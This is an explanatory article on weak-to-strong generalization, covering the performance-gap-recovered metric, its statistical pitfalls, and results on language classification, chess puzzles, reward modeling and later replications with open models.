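# How much performance weak supervision recovers as the student model grows

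## The experiment and how recovery is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a large model trained on the imperfect answers of a smaller model ends up more accurate than the smaller model. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the experiment in 2023 to study how people might train AI systems more capable than themselves. They also measured how far the large model fell short of what it could have reached if trained on correct answers. A larger model makes up more of this shortfall on some tasks and less on others.

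Companies train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This works only as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expected that raters would eventually be unable to do this. For example, if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, no rater could reliably check whether it was safe or did what the user wanted. No model in 2023 outperformed people across the board, so the researchers could not test the problem directly and instead put a small model in the human's place.

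### Three training runs

The models in the experiment are pretrained, which means that they have already learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. Finetuning is further training on examples of one task. For each task, Burns and colleagues finetune three times:

1. A small model trains on correct labels (the right answers to the task's examples). This model is the weak supervisor. It then answers a fresh set of examples, and those answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
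2. A larger model, the strong student, trains on the weak labels.
3. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

Researchers test all three models on the same examples and mark their answers against the correct ones. In the first run, the supervisor labels examples it wasn't trained on, because a model can memorise its training data, and memorised labels would make the supervisor look more accurate than it is. For the language tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. For chess, they used 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining.

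The student could do better than its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task. If so, the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use, and labels that are right most of the time might be enough for that. But training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, so one might expect it to copy the supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the stand-in is imperfect, both of which would make the results look better than they should. First, a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may easily copy its human raters' mistakes, whereas the students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models. Second, pretraining text contains a lot of human-level work, which may make human-level abilities easier to draw out than superhuman ones.

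Weak labels can be soft or hard. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on a yes-or-no question, the soft label is 0.55, and training pulls the student's own probability towards that number. The hard label is just "yes", so it carries the same weight in training as an answer the supervisor gave with 99% confidence. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their 22 language tasks, all recast as two-way choices, and for reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. For chess they used hard labels, each being the move the supervisor rated most likely.

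The amount of training also differed. Language students went through the data twice, with early stopping based on held-out weak labels. Chess students went through it five times and reward models once, both without early stopping. So when chess and language show opposite trends, the two setups differ in training as well as in task.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

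PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose that on a hypothetical task the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 12/20, or 60%. PGR is zero when the student only matches its supervisor and 100% when it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

A student that imitated its weak supervisor perfectly would have a recovery score of zero. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, a replication with openly available models, draws the slightly odd conclusion that recovery depends on the student not being too good at what it is trained to do.

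PGR can be negative or exceed 100%. A negative value means the student scored below its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) finetuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on mathematical solutions from three smaller models. They used naive finetuning, which doesn't correct for the supervisor's errors, and PGR ranged from about −26% to 22% across two sets of problems. Values above 100% occur because the ceiling is only the score that one training recipe reached with correct labels, and another recipe can exceed it.

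Later papers still use this measure. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same three runs and formula. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods and scored every method by its PGR. But nobody could compute PGR in the situation the experiment imitates, because the ceiling requires correct labels, which people would no longer have.

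### Holding the supervisor fixed

In a fixed-supervisor sweep, researchers take one supervisor and train students of increasing size on its labels. The supervisor's score is then a constant, and two quantities are left to move. Write g for the student's gain over the supervisor and G for the ceiling's gain over the supervisor:

PGR = g / G

Both gains, G and g, usually grow with the size of the student. A larger model tends to do better with correct labels, which raises G, and may also do better with weak ones, which raises g. PGR rises only if g grows proportionally faster than G. If G goes up by half from one student to the next, g has to go up by more than half for PGR to rise.

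There is another way to put the condition. Let the next student's ceiling be ΔG points higher and its score Δg points higher, with G and ΔG both positive. Then

(g + Δg) / (G + ΔG) > g / G exactly when Δg / ΔG > g / G

PGR rises only if the student gains a larger share of any increase in ceiling accuracy than it has recovered of the existing gap. At a PGR of 40%, for example, student accuracy must rise by more than 0.4 points for each extra point of ceiling accuracy.

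Three invented sweeps show how this plays out. In all of them the supervisor scores 60% and the ceilings are the same.

| | Small student | Medium student | Large student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Ceiling's gain, G | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sweep A: student score (PGR) | 63 (30%) | 69 (45%) | 78 (60%) |
| Sweep B: student score (PGR) | 65 (50%) | 65 (25%) | 65 (17%) |
| Sweep C: student score (PGR) | 65 (50%) | 68 (40%) | 70 (33%) |

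PGR rises in sweep A. In sweep B, the student's accuracy stays at 65% at every size, and PGR falls only because the ceiling rises. In sweep C, PGR falls from 50% to 33% even though the large student is five points more accurate than the small one. A falling PGR means that larger models leave a growing fraction of their potential gain unused, but it does not by itself mean that weak supervision produces worse models as they grow.

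A rising PGR curve is also hard to interpret without the accuracies behind it. In sweep A, the distance from student to ceiling grows from 7 points to 11 and then 12, so the large student loses more accuracy to bad labels than the small one does, even though it recovers a greater share. The ceiling can also fall as models grow. Burns and colleagues found language datasets on which larger models did worse even with correct labels. When that happens, G shrinks, and PGR can rise without the student improving.

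### When the gap is small

PGR divides by the gap G, so it becomes erratic when G is near zero. An error of one point in the student's score shifts PGR by 5 percentage points if the gap is 20 points, and by 50 if the gap is 2. Errors of this size are common. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone.

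*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a mathematics experiment in which the supervisor scores 11.4% and the ceiling is 19.6%. The gap is 8.2 points, so each point of accuracy equals about 12 points of PGR. Students trained under different settings scored between 12.0% and 21.8%, which corresponds to PGRs of 7% to 127%. A difference of a few points of accuracy between two settings therefore looks much larger when reported as PGR.

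PGR is uninformative when the supervisor scores about as well as the ceiling, because there is almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. On four datasets the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of a possible 1, and the team left those datasets out of its later comparisons. If the supervisor scores *above* the ceiling, the denominator turns negative and a student that does worse than its supervisor gets a positive PGR. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and leaves the cells blank. Wen and colleagues avoided the problem by picking two models with a substantial performance gap.

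A small gap is harder to avoid in a sweep, because the smallest students are often only a little larger than the supervisor. G therefore tends to be smallest, and PGR least reliable, at that end of the curve. Every point also depends on the supervisor's score, so an error in that score can distort the whole curve. Suppose a supervisor truly scores 60%, the ceilings are 64%, 70% and 80%, and the students score 62%, 65% and 70%. PGR is 50% at every size. If the test puts the supervisor at 61%, PGR comes out at 33%, 44% and 47%, and appears to rise with size. If the test puts it at 59%, PGR comes out at 60%, 55% and 52%, and appears to fall. A modest slope is therefore weak evidence of a trend unless the gap is already wide for the smallest students or the pattern repeats with other supervisors.

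### Recovery over the untrained student

Some researchers use the word "recovery" for a different ratio. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, start from the student's own score before any finetuning:

Recovery over the untrained student = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

When the supervisor is fixed across a sweep, its score stays constant while the untrained student's score usually rises with size, so recovery over the untrained student excludes what a larger student could already do. With a supervisor at 60%, a student that scores 78% untrained, 80% after weak labels and 88% after correct ones has a PGR of 71% but a recovery over the untrained student of only 20%. The two measures can therefore follow different trends across the same runs, as they do for one of the model families that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested.

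### The three directions reported in 2023

Burns and colleagues reported their results as PGR. With naive finetuning, PGR on language classification rose as the student grew. On chess puzzles, for a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. In reward modeling it stayed low, usually around 10%, and did not clearly improve with larger students. The students came from the same family of models in all three cases, and the researchers left open why weak supervision worked so much better on the language tasks than in reward modeling.

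## Language classification: recovery rises with student size

Burns and colleagues measured how recovery rises with student size on 22 public datasets. Some test commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. Others require judging whether a text is positive or negative, an excuse is valid, or one sentence follows from another.

Many of the datasets were originally multiple choice. In the two-way version of SciQ, a set of science questions, the model sees a question with one proposed answer and judges whether the answer is right. The researchers kept as many right answers as wrong ones for each question. Where "yes" or "no" still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped examples at random until the two were equal, so guessing scores 50% on every dataset.

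A language model normally produces text, so the researchers replaced its last layer with one that has two outputs, initialised with the model's existing weights for "0" and "1". When they split each dataset between supervisor and student, they kept examples that shared a question or passage in the same half. Otherwise the supervisor would have labelled questions it had already seen in another form.

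The training settings were chosen using only the smaller models and eight of the datasets. GPT-4, the largest student, was not used, so its high recovery is unlikely to come from settings that happened to suit it.

### How much the students recovered

With naive finetuning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. PGR rose with both student size and supervisor size, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

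On most of the datasets, larger models also did better when trained on correct labels, so PGR could rise only if the students' accuracy rose too. At least on those datasets, the trend therefore reflects better students rather than a side effect of the formula.

Burns and colleagues list among their main findings that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a "GPT-2-level" model supervises it, but they later put the median PGR for the smallest supervisor and the largest student at about 25%. These figures seem to conflict, but they probably describe different supervisors. None of the models in the experiment was GPT-2, and the smallest had roughly a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute, so a model comparable to GPT-2 could be well above the bottom of the range. Since PGR rises with supervisor size, supervision from such a model would then produce a higher figure. This reading isn't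 certain, because the researchers report the same PGR for their improved method, nearly 80%, whether they describe the supervisor as "GPT-2-level" or as the smallest model.

If the reading is right, how much performance students recover depends heavily on which supervisor is used. With the smallest supervisor, even GPT-4 recovers only about a quarter of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling under naive finetuning. The recovery values above 50% come from experiments with better supervisors.

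### Differences between datasets

These figures are all medians across the 22 datasets, and a median can rise even when PGR falls on some datasets. For example, PGR on three datasets might be 10%, 20% and 60% for a small student, and 5%, 40% and 65% for a large one. The median would double from 20% to 40%, even though PGR on the first dataset would halve.

Results vary considerably across datasets. On some, accuracy ranges from about 50%, no better than guessing, to around 90%. On one, every model scores between roughly 80% and 90%, so the gap is at most about ten points and PGR is erratic. Using the median keeps a few erratic values from dominating the curve.

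Burns and colleagues report that on a few datasets the ceiling eventually falls as models grow, so a rising PGR means little there. Knowing which datasets these are could help explain why recovery rises on some tasks and falls on others, for example if the ethics datasets behaved differently from the science questions. But the researchers replaced the dataset names with numbers in their plots, for confidentiality, and published the results as curves without a table of scores. The 2023 results therefore establish a rising median for a mixed collection of language tasks, but readers can't tell which kinds of task drive it.

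### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to discourage the student from copying wrong labels by adding an auxiliary confidence loss. This extra term in the training objective strengthens the student's current answer, even when that answer contradicts the weak label.

Training adjusts a model so as to lower a number called the loss. For a yes-or-no question the usual loss is the cross-entropy. If the student gives "yes" a probability p and the target is q, then

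CE(p, q) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q. In naive finetuning the target is just the weak label. The confidence loss has two targets:

L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, s)

Here w is the weak label, s is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much the student's answer counts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student gives a probability of "yes" for each example in a batch of 32.
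2. The training program rounds the 16 highest probabilities up to 1 and the 16 lowest down to 0. These are the values of s.
3. It calculates the loss for each example from w and s, and adjusts the student to lower it.

The two terms can be combined, because cross-entropy is linear in its target:

L = CE(p, (1 − α)w + αs)

The student trains towards a weighted average of the weak label and its own rounded answer, with α as the weight on its own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.8, which rounds up to 1. Naive finetuning would pull the student down to 0.3, which means "no". With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still answers "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident.

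Once α reaches 0.5, no weak label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's rounded answer, so a wrong weak label can weaken a correct answer but can't reverse it on its own. This also protects the student's mistakes, so the student needs time to learn the task from the weak labels first. In the experiments, α therefore started at 0 and rose steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

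Rounding exactly half of the predictions in each batch up to 1 takes advantage of the datasets being balanced. Without this step, a student that leaned towards "yes" would lean further that way as it trained. The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few cases. It is practical only when a task has few possible answers, which is one reason the method suits language classification better than chess.

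The confidence loss helped most when the gap in size between supervisor and student was widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, students recovered almost the whole performance gap even from the smallest supervisors. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. For small students, though, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning. It also helped little, or did harm, on some of the datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels.

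The method slightly lowers recovery for small students and raises it a lot for large ones, so recovery rises more steeply with student size. This is plausibly because the method relies on the student's own answers. A large pretrained model is right more often than its supervisor, so strengthening its answers mostly corrects the weak labels. A small student has less knowledge to add to the weak labels, and strengthening its answers may preserve errors that those labels would have corrected.

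Some of the extra steepness could also come from α, which was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes the same loss with a fixed weight, usually 0.5. Training students of every size with that fixed weight would show how much of the effect is due to size alone.

Burns and colleagues also tried more general ways of restraining the student. These were stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard methods against overfitting, and LoRA, which limits how much finetuning can change a model. None brought a significant improvement. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The researchers did not fully tune these alternatives, so better versions might still work.

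### Overfitting to the weak labels

With unlimited training data, naive finetuning should in theory teach the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, but real training stops long before that point. The student's accuracy usually rises at first as it learns what the task is. Later it can fall because the student also learns the supervisor's errors.

To measure how much accuracy is lost this way, Burns and colleagues checked students against the correct answers throughout training and picked the best stopping point. On the language tasks, PGR at that point was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and about 10 points higher than with the stopping rule behind the main results, which uses only weak labels. Picking the best point requires correct labels, which wouldn't be available in the situation the experiment imitates. The figures may be slightly too high, because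 the best of several noisy test scores is partly due to luck.

Overfitting reduces recovery more when the student is much larger than the supervisor. For those pairs, the best stopping point beat the usual rule by about 15 points of PGR instead of 10. These are the largest students in a fixed-supervisor sweep, so overfitting probably flattens the naive curve. With the confidence loss, the difference shrinks to about 5 points, so part of the method's advantage at wide gaps seems to come from preventing overfitting. Consistent with this, larger students in the same experiments copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than small ones did, and fewer still with the confidence loss.

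### What large models can do from a prompt

A student might recover a large share of the gap because it can already do the task. Burns and colleagues investigated this by prompting the models instead of finetuning them on seven of the datasets. The zero-shot prompt contained a description of the task and an instruction to answer 1 or 0, and the few-shot prompt also contained five examples with correct answers.

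Most of the models did poorly in both versions, but accuracy rose sharply at the largest sizes. With five examples, the largest models matched finetuning on correct labels on many of the tasks. It seems that very large models need little more than an indication of the task, whereas smaller ones have to learn some of it from the labels.

The researchers then used a weak supervisor's answers in the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct answers, and it improved with better supervisors. For small students this worked worse than naive finetuning on a whole training set of weak labels, but for the largest it worked as well or better, probably because five examples give the student little chance to learn the supervisor's errors. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally worked better than using the five examples.

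These results suggest that the rising trend could come from the students' zero-shot accuracy. If that accuracy climbs steeply with size while the supervisor stays the same, PGR can rise even if the weak labels help a large student no more than they help a small one. Measuring recovery over the untrained student would help to test this, but the 2023 results for language tasks use only PGR.

There are two reasons for caution. The prompting results are averages over seven datasets, so they don't show whether PGR rises fastest on the datasets where zero-shot accuracy rises fastest. Also, many of the tasks may have appeared in the pretraining text in some form. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that this text included simple science questions like those in SciQ. They suspect that such exposure helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, the prompting scores overstate how easily weak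 labels could bring out the same abilities.

Another experiment suggests that students take in more of the task than their answers reveal. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. The team trained probes on correct labels for a subset of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
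| Probe on the model after finetuning on weak labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on correct labels, no probe | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the first probe and full finetuning. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Some of the accuracy that naive finetuning fails to recover is therefore present in the student, but extracting it with a probe again requires correct labels.

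The team also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment using probes instead of finetuning for both supervisors and students, and found qualitatively similar trends. The effect of model size therefore doesn't seem to depend on retraining the entire model.

### Replications with open models

Outside researchers can't rerun the original sweeps because most of the models in the GPT-4 series were never public. EleutherAI instead used open models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, on the same 22 datasets, two others, and a second version of SciQ. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that remained after excluding four with almost no gap to recover. The two models came from different developers, so the effect does not require a supervisor and student from the same series.

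EleutherAI's scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's because EleutherAI measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. A model can do well on this measure and still have mediocre accuracy if its cutoff between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place.

The evidence that the confidence loss improves on ordinary cross-entropy was weak. It did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, and if the two losses were equally good, a split at least that favourable would occur only about 1% of the time. But two statistical tests that also weigh the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual threshold of 0.05, because the differences were larger on the few datasets where cross-entropy did better.

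This doesn't contradict the jump from 25% to nearly 80%. The team estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's scale by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of model size. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B has about 0.002% of GPT-4's compute and about 250 times its supervisor's. OpenAI's widest gap was a factor of about ten million, and its curves show little effect from the confidence loss at the smaller scale.

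EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Several other changes to the training also failed, so the team suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. They warned that this may not hold for larger models.

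None of this tests whether recovery rises with student size, because one pair of models gives only one PGR value per dataset, and showing a trend requires several. Testing that would require the same supervisor to label data for students smaller and larger than Llama 3 8B, preferably from one model family, so that differences in pretraining aren't confused with differences in size.

A later experiment covers more models but has the same limitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs with the confidence loss on 15 of the datasets. On average, the students scored 75.1% before training, the supervisors 79.2%, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which implies a PGR of about 46%. Recovery measured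 from the untrained students' score is higher, about 66%, because the students began below their supervisors. The students are so similar in size that any difference between them could easily come from the model family.

The experiment suggests a possible reason why datasets differ so much. Goel and colleagues measured how similar the supervisor's and student's errors were before training, adjusting for the overlap expected by chance. Students gained more on tasks where the errors were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between the two models. With those held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

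They also argue that the usual ceiling is too low, because supervisors get some questions right that the ceiling model gets wrong. The trained students answered 42.2% of those questions correctly. A student that combined everything the supervisor and the ceiling model knew would score 89.2% on average. With that score as the ceiling, the same students recovered only about 33% of the gap. If supervisors add less to what larger models know, the choice of ceiling could affect the slope of a PGR curve as well as its height.

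In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested open models with several student sizes on multiple-choice questions, a related kind of task. Whether recovery rose or fell as the student grew depended on the model family.

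## Chess puzzles: recovery falls as the gap widens

On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that, with the supervisor held fixed, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the language trend. Some students were less accurate after training on the weak labels than before.

### The task

The puzzles come from Lichess, a chess website. Each consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from there, but the model only has to give the first move. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* that several moves may be reasonable in an ordinary position, whereas a puzzle has a single best line. This makes answers easy to mark.

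The model doesn't see a board. It gets the list of moves played so far, in the standard notation for recording games, and has to write the next one. The list for one of the easier puzzles ends like this:

> 20. Rxe8+ 20... Rxe8 21. Be3 21... b6 22. Rc1 22...

The correct answer is Qxc1+, in which Black's queen takes the rook on c1 and gives check. The move forces checkmate, though it looks like a blunder because White's bishop can take the queen. If the bishop does so, it stops blocking the e-file, and Black's rook gives checkmate on e1. White's only other legal reply is to block the check with the queen, which Black then takes, also with checkmate. To find Qxc1+, the model has to work out where every piece stands from 22 moves of text, and then look two moves ahead.

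Every puzzle has an Elo rating, as chess players do. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle, so the puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. The puzzle above is rated 695. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested chess programs on a sample of 10,000 Lichess puzzles with ratings from 399 to 2867. Burns and colleagues also print a harder example, rated 2253, whose answer is a queen move that neither captures anything nor gives check.

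Supervisor and student each trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student on hard labels, and the test set held another 5,000.

Guessing almost never works on chess puzzles because the model writes a move instead of choosing between two answers. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random legal move would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 50% on the language tasks. Wrong labels also carry less information than they do on a yes-or-no question, because ruling out one move still leaves dozens of others.

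GPT-4's pretraining data included many chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, recorded in the same notation as the puzzles. These records contain the moves people played, which are often not the best ones.

### Why recovery fell

As on the language tasks, students almost always did better than their supervisors. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and student accuracy hardly changed with student size. Larger supervisors produced much higher PGRs, above 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. But for a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew.

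The values above 40% come from pairs with small gaps, where PGR is least reliable. The downward trend is more trustworthy than any single value because it appeared with more than one supervisor.

A fall in PGR can come from a higher ceiling, a less accurate student, or both. Using g for the student's gain over the supervisor and G for the ceiling's gain, with 1 and 2 standing for the smaller and larger student, the change is

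PGR₂ − PGR₁ = (g₂ − g₁) / G₂ − g₁ (1/G₁ − 1/G₂)

The first term is the effect of the student's own accuracy. The second is the effect of the ceiling. As an invented example, suppose the supervisor scores 30%, the smaller student 42% and the smaller student's ceiling is 55%, for a PGR of 48%. The larger student's ceiling is 70%. The table shows three scores that the larger student might get:

| Larger student's score | PGR | Effect of student's accuracy | Effect of ceiling |
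|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 40% | +10 | −18 |
| 42% | 30% | 0 | −18 |
| 38% | 20% | −10 | −18 |

PGR falls in every row, but only in the last row is the larger student actually worse at chess.

Burns and colleagues report that student accuracy levelled off as the gap between student and supervisor widened. If PGR falls while student accuracy stays level, the ceiling must be rising. At wide gaps, then, the chess results look most like the middle row. Larger models got better at puzzles when trained on correct moves, but hardly any of this improvement appeared when they were trained on a weak supervisor's moves. Burns and colleagues published curves but no table of scores, so readers can't calculate the exact split.

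Some of the results may belong in the bottom row. The researchers describe the accuracy curves as concave, meaning that each increase in model size adds less than the one before. They also say the curves may show inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. A concave curve can level off, or it can peak and turn down. If it turns down, a larger model trained on the same weak labels plays worse chess.

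The researchers mention inverse scaling only as a possibility, and small drops in accuracy would not establish it. On a test of this size, the difference in accuracy between two students near 50% has a standard error of up to about one percentage point, and variation between training runs would add to that. A convincing case would need a drop of several points, or the same drop with several supervisors.

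The training settings may also have contributed. On the language tasks, students much larger than their supervisors lost the most accuracy to overfitting, even though they went through the data only twice. Chess students went through their data five times, without early stopping. The researchers measured the effect of overfitting on language and reward modeling but published no figure for chess, so it isn't clear how much overfitting flattened the chess curves. Larger chess students agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, which is some evidence against overfitting as the main cause.

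### Students that did worse than before training

Burns and colleagues also compared the students with the zero-shot scores of the same models, which receive the list of moves and continue it as they would any text. Since pretraining included many games in this format, the zero-shot score is a demanding baseline. Other work confirms that a language model can play quite well this way. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model built for general text, the full move list of each of their 10,000 puzzles. It got every move of the solution right in 66.5% of them.

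Zero-shot accuracy on the puzzles rose with model size. Finetuning with a much weaker supervisor sometimes lowered a student's accuracy below its zero-shot level.

With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as the student grew, while zero-shot accuracy kept rising. Finetuning therefore compares worse with zero-shot use for larger students. Bad labels can reduce a large model's accuracy more because a small model can barely play to begin with.

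PGR doesn't show this because it leaves out the student's score before training. Suppose the supervisor scores 20%, the student scores 35% before training and 30% after, and the ceiling is 60%. PGR is 25%, which looks like a modest success. But recovery over the untrained student is −20%, because training lowered the student's score by five points.

Weak labels could lower the score by removing some of the model's ability to find good moves, or by teaching it to write the kind of move its supervisor would choose while the ability remains. On the language tasks, a linear probe of the weakly trained students got more answers right than the students themselves did, which supports the second explanation for those tasks. Burns and colleagues don't report a similar probe for chess. Another test would be to finetune an affected student on a few hundred correct moves. If its accuracy recovered quickly,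 the ability was probably still there.

The damage also occurs in mathematics. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used reinforcement learning to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, then finetuned larger models on its solutions. After a single pass, every student scored close to the small model, and the 14-billion-parameter student had lost 32 points of accuracy. A second stage of training did not repair the loss, but it used the same weak teacher, so the result doesn't settle whether the ability was gone.

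Zero-shot scores probably underestimate the chess models' original ability, which finetuning could damage. A model that continues a game record predicts what a player rated 1800 or higher would do, and such players often miss the best move. The same model might score higher if the prompt made clear that the position has a winning tactic.

### Training only on easy puzzles

A weak supervisor probably labels easy puzzles well and hard ones badly, so its useful labels would mostly be for easy puzzles. To study this separately from the effect of wrong labels, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles, using the correct moves as labels.

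They tried six upper limits for an easy puzzle's rating, from 800 to 1300, and finetuned models on 50,000 puzzles below each limit, except at 800, where the dataset didn't contain enough and they used 25,000. They compared the results with zero-shot scores and with models trained on puzzles of every difficulty.

Across the whole test set, models trained on easy puzzles did better than zero-shot, even when those puzzles were rated no higher than 800. The benefit extended to puzzles harder than the ones they trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did about as well as zero-shot or slightly worse.

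So even correct labels don't improve play on hard puzzles if they cover only easy ones. Weak labels are probably worse, since they also include wrong moves for the hard puzzles. This could explain why some students fell below their zero-shot scores. It could also explain part of the fall in PGR. If larger models raise their ceiling mainly by solving more hard puzzles, they improve where weak labels help least. But the researchers published scores by difficulty only for models trained on correct moves, so these explanations are guesses.

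The guess also depends on whether puzzles that are hard for people are hard for models. The rating reflects how often people solve the whole sequence, while the models give only the first move. When Tang and colleagues tested language models on first moves, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95% on beginner puzzles to 31% on expert ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 88% to 44%. DeepSeek-R1, a much weaker player, scored between 10% and 16% at all four levels and did slightly better on expert puzzles than on beginner ones. Human ratings seem to match difficulty well only for models that play well. A weak supervisor plays poorly, so its correct labels may be less concentrated on easy puzzles than one would expect.

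As on the language tasks, keeping just the supervisor's most confident labels helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Recovery on chess puzzles was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones, a method called bootstrapping. Alignment researchers had earlier suggested that people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and so on.

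In the chess experiment, each chain had two intermediate models:

1. The weak supervisor, which has trained on correct moves, labels 50,000 puzzles.
2. A somewhat larger model trains on those labels and then labels 50,000 new puzzles.
3. A third, larger model trains on the new labels and labels another 50,000.
4. The largest model trains on the labels from the third.

Only the original supervisor trains on correct moves. Each student in the chain trains on 50,000 puzzles, the same number as in the direct method, so the final student doesn't benefit from extra examples.

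Bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising with student size. The original weak labels therefore contained enough information to train a better large student than direct training produced.

Training progressively larger students in small steps can recover more performance than training the largest one directly. Suppose the supervisor scores 20% and the three students' ceilings are 30%, 45% and 60%. If each student supervises the next, and each step recovers 40% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the student's ceiling, the students score 24%, 32.4% and 43.4%. If the original supervisor trains the largest student directly and only 10% of the gap is recovered, that student scores 24%.

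In this calculation, the chain would do better even if direct training also recovered 40%, since the student would then score only 36%. In theory, small steps should therefore help even when recovery doesn't fall as the gap widens. This assumes that a student supervises as well as a model that reached the same accuracy by training on correct labels. The assumption could fail if a student passes on its supervisor's mistakes in a form that the next student easily learns.

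In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues expected this, because PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap widened, so small steps had no advantage in PGR. By the calculation above, some gain should still have appeared. Either the intermediate students were poor supervisors, or the gain was too small to notice. The second explanation is plausible for reward modeling, where each step would recover only about 10% of a gap.

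Bao and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in 2026. In their method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions to mathematics problems and the teacher rates each piece of the text. Only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned from correct answers. The researchers either used it to train a larger student directly or went through a chain of intermediate sizes. The table shows each student's best accuracy with the standard version of the method:

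| Student's parameters | Direct training | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The chains did worse at every size, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. Three more chains that used a modified version of the method also did worse. The differences are mostly about one point and each comes from a single run, so it is uncertain how much worse the chains are. But a clear benefit like the one on chess would have been visible.

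The same experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will teach. The 0.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 39.8%, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reached 53.0% and then served as the next teacher. Although it was about 13 points more accurate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was a slightly worse teacher for the 3-billion-parameter student than the 0.5-billion-parameter model was. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage of such a chain may pass on only part of what the original teacher learned.

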